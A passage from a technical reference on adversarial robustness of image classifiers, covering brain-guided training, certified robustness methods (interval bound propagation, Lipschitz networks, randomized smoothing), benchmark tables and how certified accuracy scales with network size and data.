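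Brain recordings can also guide training. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to match activity in seven areas of the human visual cortex. Networks matched to later areas were more robust to PGD attacks than those matched to earlier ones. The benefit disappeared when the training paired the brain responses with the wrong images, so it came from what the recordings captured about each image.

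The more robust of these networks also relied more on detail in a medium-scale band that is especially important for human object recognition, with a correlation of 0.98. But when Shao and colleagues trained networks to rely more on that band, robustness didn't improve and sometimes got worse. Training them to rely more on coarse detail helped only modestly. Because even a correlation this strong didn't identify the cause, there is good reason for caution about the correlation between dimension and robustness across 18 networks.

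### Whether the mismatch has to remain

None of these studies found a level of mismatch that networks cannot go below. Adversarial training already reduces reliance on non-robust features, and the most robust networks have far lower participation ratios than ordinary ones. Salvatore and colleagues think other training methods could reduce the dimension. One could test this by penalising high dimension during training and comparing AutoAttack scores at equal compute. If the scores rose well above the fitted scaling curve, the curve would reflect a fault in the training method.

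Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial problem that many classifiers can solve with perfect accuracy. Ordinary training finds a fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Such a classifier may not exist for photographs, but the example proves that useful non-robust features don't by themselves rule one out.

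## Networks with proven robustness

Certified accuracy counts only images on which the network is proven robust, so no attack can lower it. Robustness measured by running attacks can fall when someone finds a better attack, as happened with MeanSparse and the multi-resolution ensemble.

These guarantees hold only if the proofs are sound. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in the code of a well-known certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more digits than would be possible if the certificates were correct. Proofs can fail because computers round numbers, and because some programs stop calculating a network's sensitivity too early and so underestimate it.

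### Tracking the range of every value

Interval bound propagation computes how far each value inside a network could move under attack:

1. Replace each pixel value with a range, for example from 8 levels below it to 8 levels above.
2. Find the lowest and highest possible result of each weighted sum in the next layer. For the lowest, use the bottom of the range for inputs with positive weights and the top for inputs with negative weights.
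3. Apply the activation function to both ends. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a range from −0.1 to 0.3 becomes 0 to 0.3.
4. Continue to the final scores. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class.

The ranges always contain the true values, but they are often too wide. Suppose an image has only two values, x between 0.5 and 0.7 and y between 0.4 and 0.6. The network computes a = x + y and b = ReLU(x − y), and answers "cat" if a − b is above 0.7. Here a is between 0.9 and 1.3 and b is between 0 and 0.3, so the method calculates that a − b could be as low as 0.6. The proof fails because 0.6 is below the threshold, even though a − b never falls below 0.8 and the answer is always "cat". The calculated minimum is too low because the method combines the lowest a, which requires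 x to be 0.5, with the highest b, which requires x to be 0.7. Errors like this build up from layer to layer, so deep networks are harder to certify.

Researchers therefore train networks to have narrow ranges by adding the worst case from the interval calculation to the training loss. Most recent methods combine this with adversarial training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, which also trains the network to match its outputs on attacked images to those of an adversarially trained "teacher" network on clean images. Training with more precise bounds surprisingly gives worse results, perhaps because such bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimize.

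After training, researchers certify the network with a slower and more precise verifier, which splits difficult cases into smaller ones. A typical time limit is 1,000 seconds per image. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that 100 seconds was enough to compare training methods on CIFAR-10. For one method, the shorter limit cut the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

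### Limiting how fast the output can change

A network with a known Lipschitz constant L needs no separate verifier. If F_y is the score of the winning class, then no ℓ2 change shorter than

$$r = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the answer. The numerator is the margin between the two highest scores. The √2 is there because an attacker can lower the winning score and raise its rival at the same time.

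For example, if L is 1 and the scores are 0.84 for "cat" and 0.50 for "dog", the margin is 0.34 and the certified radius is 0.24. An attacker who alters a single pixel value would have to shift it by more than 61 levels. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image for which a network of this kind has about the same certified radius. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on that image, but a perturbation of at most 0.07 reduced it to zero. A large margin therefore doesn't guarantee robustness unless L is small.

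It is hard to build an accurate network with a small, known L. The constants of successive layers multiply, so if each of 20 layers can stretch a change by a factor of 1.5, the bound for the whole network is about 3,300. This would reduce the radius in the example from 0.24 to 0.00007. Designers therefore make sure no layer can stretch a change, usually by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

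Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build each orthogonal matrix W of their network, BRONet, from an unrestricted matrix V:

$$W = I - 2V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

The matrix W reverses every direction spanned by the columns of the matrix V and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts with orthogonal matrices and keeps them orthogonal throughout training. It also replaces convolutions with one-pixel shifts, which take less computation and allow much larger networks. It approximates each training step and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. It also trains in low-precision arithmetic, which is a concern because Brau and colleagues warn that the certificates depend on the accuracy of the whole calculation.

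Standard transformers can't use this method, because their attention layers multiply functions of the input together and have no finite Lipschitz constant. *LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) replaced attention with shifts and certified 65.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. It cites 78.1% for a residual network with the same number of parameters. So far, transformers lead on the attack benchmark but not in certified accuracy.

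### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any network f. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs f on each, and returns the class that f chooses most often. A small change to the image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a lopsided vote. If f chooses the leading class for a share p_A of all possible noisy copies and the runner-up for a share p_B, the vote is safe from any ℓ2 change shorter than

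$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Researchers can't compute the exact shares, so they estimate them from a sample. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual simplification, which takes a cautious lower estimate p of the leading share and gives all the remaining votes to one rival. The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(p).

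Suppose σ is 0.25, or 64 pixel levels, and the network labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 98.65%. That share corresponds to 2.21 standard deviations, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.21, or 0.55.

The guarantee is probabilistic, since each certificate in this example has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. Certifying an image also takes a lot of computation, typically 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network, and Hu and colleagues note that most evaluations have used at most 1,000 test images for this reason. The network also has to be trained on noisy images, or its votes are spread across classes and the certified accuracy drops sharply.

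Lin and colleagues avoid most of the runs. They use a single pass to estimate how noise would affect the network's scores, then sample votes from that estimate. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices. But the confidence bound covers only sampling error, so the certificate also depends on the estimate being accurate enough.

### Proven accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks

For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares AD-CERT with earlier methods:

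| Method | Clean (trained for 2/255) | Certified at 2/255 | Clean (trained for 8/255) | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training (IBP) | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| Interval and adversarial training (MTL-IBP) | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

SortNet is a specialised Lipschitz network, and the others are ordinary ReLU networks with seven layers. At 2/255, newer methods reach certified accuracy about nine points higher than interval training alone. The record at that radius is now less than 2.5 points below the 67.49% cap that Zhang and Sun calculated, and a certified score above the cap would disprove it.

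At 8/255, the gain over interval training is only about half a point. Kaulen and colleagues tuned four interval-based methods with the same search procedure and also found that progress had stalled at this budget. The oldest method was still among the best for users who wanted higher clean accuracy. They criticised the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images, and every method did worse when they used separate images for tuning. The proofs for individual test images remain valid, but published percentages are probably a little higher than the same networks would score on new images.

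Attacks leave 74.97% standing at 8/255 for the best vision transformer, about 39 points more than AD-CERT can prove for its own network. Very little of this difference comes from failed proofs:

| Network, at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer of 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% | not measured |
| Seven-layer teacher, adversarially trained | 73.55% | 41.99% | close to 0% |
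| Seven-layer network trained with AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The seven-layer teacher, a much smaller network trained without the 50 million synthetic images, is already 33 points behind the transformer under attack. AD-CERT's training lowers accuracy under attack by another 5.3 points, and only the last 0.85 points come from images that withstand the attack but that the verifier cannot prove robust. The AD-CERT network also mislabels 46% of clean images, so nearly three quarters of its failures occur without an attack. Its score is low mostly because it is a small network that lost accuracy when it was trained to be provable.

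SortNet's 40.39% is good evidence that some classifier is at least about 39% robust on new images of the same kind, allowing for sampling error, because SortNet didn't train on the test images. The transformer's 74.97% sets no upper limit on the ceiling, because a better network could exceed it. The true robust accuracy of the most robust published network is somewhere between 40% and 75%. The ceiling could be anywhere from about 40% to 100%, so the proofs are compatible with both the forecast of 90% and perfect robustness.

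### Proven accuracy under ℓ2 attacks

Lipschitz networks have done better under ℓ2 attacks, but at small budgets. The usual radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, and all are below the standard ℓ2 benchmark budget of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Lai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues report:

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
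|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The 81.7% is not comparable with the 35.84% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An ℓ2 certificate on CIFAR-10 needs a radius of 1.74, about 12 times as large as 36/255, to cover every ℓ∞ change of 8/255. An ℓ2 certificate of 108/255 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to about 1.9/255. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 covers every ℓ2 change of length up to 8/255, but not every longer one.

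Proven accuracy is much lower on ImageNet. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, BRONet, trained with the help of 2 million synthetic pictures, certified 40.7% of images. LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, certified 41.2% without synthetic pictures and had a clean accuracy of 57.0%. When separate networks were trained for a radius of 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4% and an earlier Lipschitz network certified 14.2%.

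### Larger certified networks

Hu and colleagues ran scaling experiments on 400 of the ImageNet classes at an ℓ2 radius of 1. They kept the network at 32 layers and made the layers wider:

| Width | Approximate parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
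| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of the parameter count added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, and the gains didn't shrink over this range. On the full set of 1,000 classes, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 points at the same radius. These results are encouraging, but a sixteenfold range of sizes is too narrow to show whether accuracy eventually levels off.

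Adding layers seemed to help less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, then fell to 26.8% with 128. But what appears to be the same 128-layer network scores 28.9% in another of their comparisons, so accuracy may not actually level off.

On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, larger networks sometimes did worse. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset. With synthetic data, going from 256 million to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at all three radii.

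### How certified accuracy grows with data

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of dataset size by training Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They made proportionally more passes through the smaller subsets, so every network received equal compute. Each doubling of the dataset added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

Certified accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images. The convolutional network reached about 62% with all 50,000 images, so at the same rate it would need about 2.4 million real images to reach 90%. The rate can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Across several datasets, certified accuracy followed an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, rises steadily in the middle and flattens again near the top. Training for longer on the same images produced much smaller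 gains, which levelled off.

Synthetic images have helped less than this rate suggests. Adding 4 million of them raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 7.7 points. This gave the network 81 times as much data, or 6.3 doublings, so each doubling added about 1.2 points. Prach and Lampert also saw diminishing gains from synthetic data when they kept the network the same size, and suggest that lower image quality may be part of the reason.

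The Lipschitz constraint does not limit these networks' performance at this scale. One of Prach and Lampert's networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training images with almost perfect certified accuracy even at a radius of 1, but did far worse on new images. When they changed one setting in the loss, a single design went from 93.2% clean accuracy with no certified accuracy to 76.8% clean accuracy with 61.7% certified accuracy. Size could matter more as datasets grow, because Lai and colleagues show that a small Lipschitz constant limits how large a margin a network can keep on many images at once.

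Prach and Lampert argue that robust networks need more data because much of the useful information in images lies in faint patterns that these networks cannot rely on. They ranked the directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary by how much of the variation each contains. The top 16 contain 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network that saw only those directions labelled just 43% of test images correctly. Removing the top 512 left only 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network reached 85%. A Lipschitz network trained on the same remainder certified 9%, no better than guessing. These faint patterns are non-robust features of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues described, and the stronger patterns are harder to learn from a limited number of examples.

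They also offer a tentative explanation of the logarithmic growth. If a network does better on pictures that resemble its training images, its accuracy should rise as the nearest training image gets closer. They estimate from measured distances that CIFAR-10 images vary in roughly 28 effective dimensions. In that many dimensions, the distance to the nearest training image shrinks approximately with the logarithm of the number of images. Reducing it to an ℓ2 distance of about 1 would take at least 10^31 images, more than a nearest-neighbour classifier could ever have in practice. A network that learns more general patterns might need far fewer.

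### When a proof fails on a robust network

At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the adversarially trained teacher for AD-CERT kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images, a small sample, within 1,000 seconds each. Retraining the same seven-layer design with AD-CERT produced a network with 65.08% certified accuracy, so the verifier clearly failed because the teacher is hard to verify, not because of a limit on what seven layers can do.

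Randomized smoothing is limited instead by the amount of noise it needs, which grows with image size for a fixed ℓ∞ budget. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies produce the same answer, the certified ℓ2 radius at 99.9% confidence is only 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Covering an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 takes a radius of 1.74, so σ must be at least 0.46, or 116 pixel levels. For a full-size ImageNet photograph and a budget of 4/255, the required radius is 6.1, so σ must be at least 1.6 times the full range from black to white. Few networks could recognise anything through that much noise. Using more copies hardly helps, because halving the noise for the same radius would take a unanimous vote of about 500 trillion copies.

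Changing the shape of the noise doesn't solve this if the noise in each pixel value is independent. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and an attacker brightens all 3,072 values of a thumbnail by 8/255, the average brightness shifts by about seven times its random variation, because independent noise mostly cancels out in an average. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. A network that classified pictures only by their brightness could then vote almost unanimously for one class on the original and for another on the altered copy. Its votes on the original would look just like those of a robust network, so no formula based on those votes alone can safely certify the image at 8/255.

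None of this limits robustness itself. Smoothing would fail to certify even the perfectly robust classifier in the cipher example at the beginning of this reference. At a σ of 0.46, the noise moves about 14% of the black and white pixels closer to the opposite colour, which garbles the message unless the code can correct that many errors.
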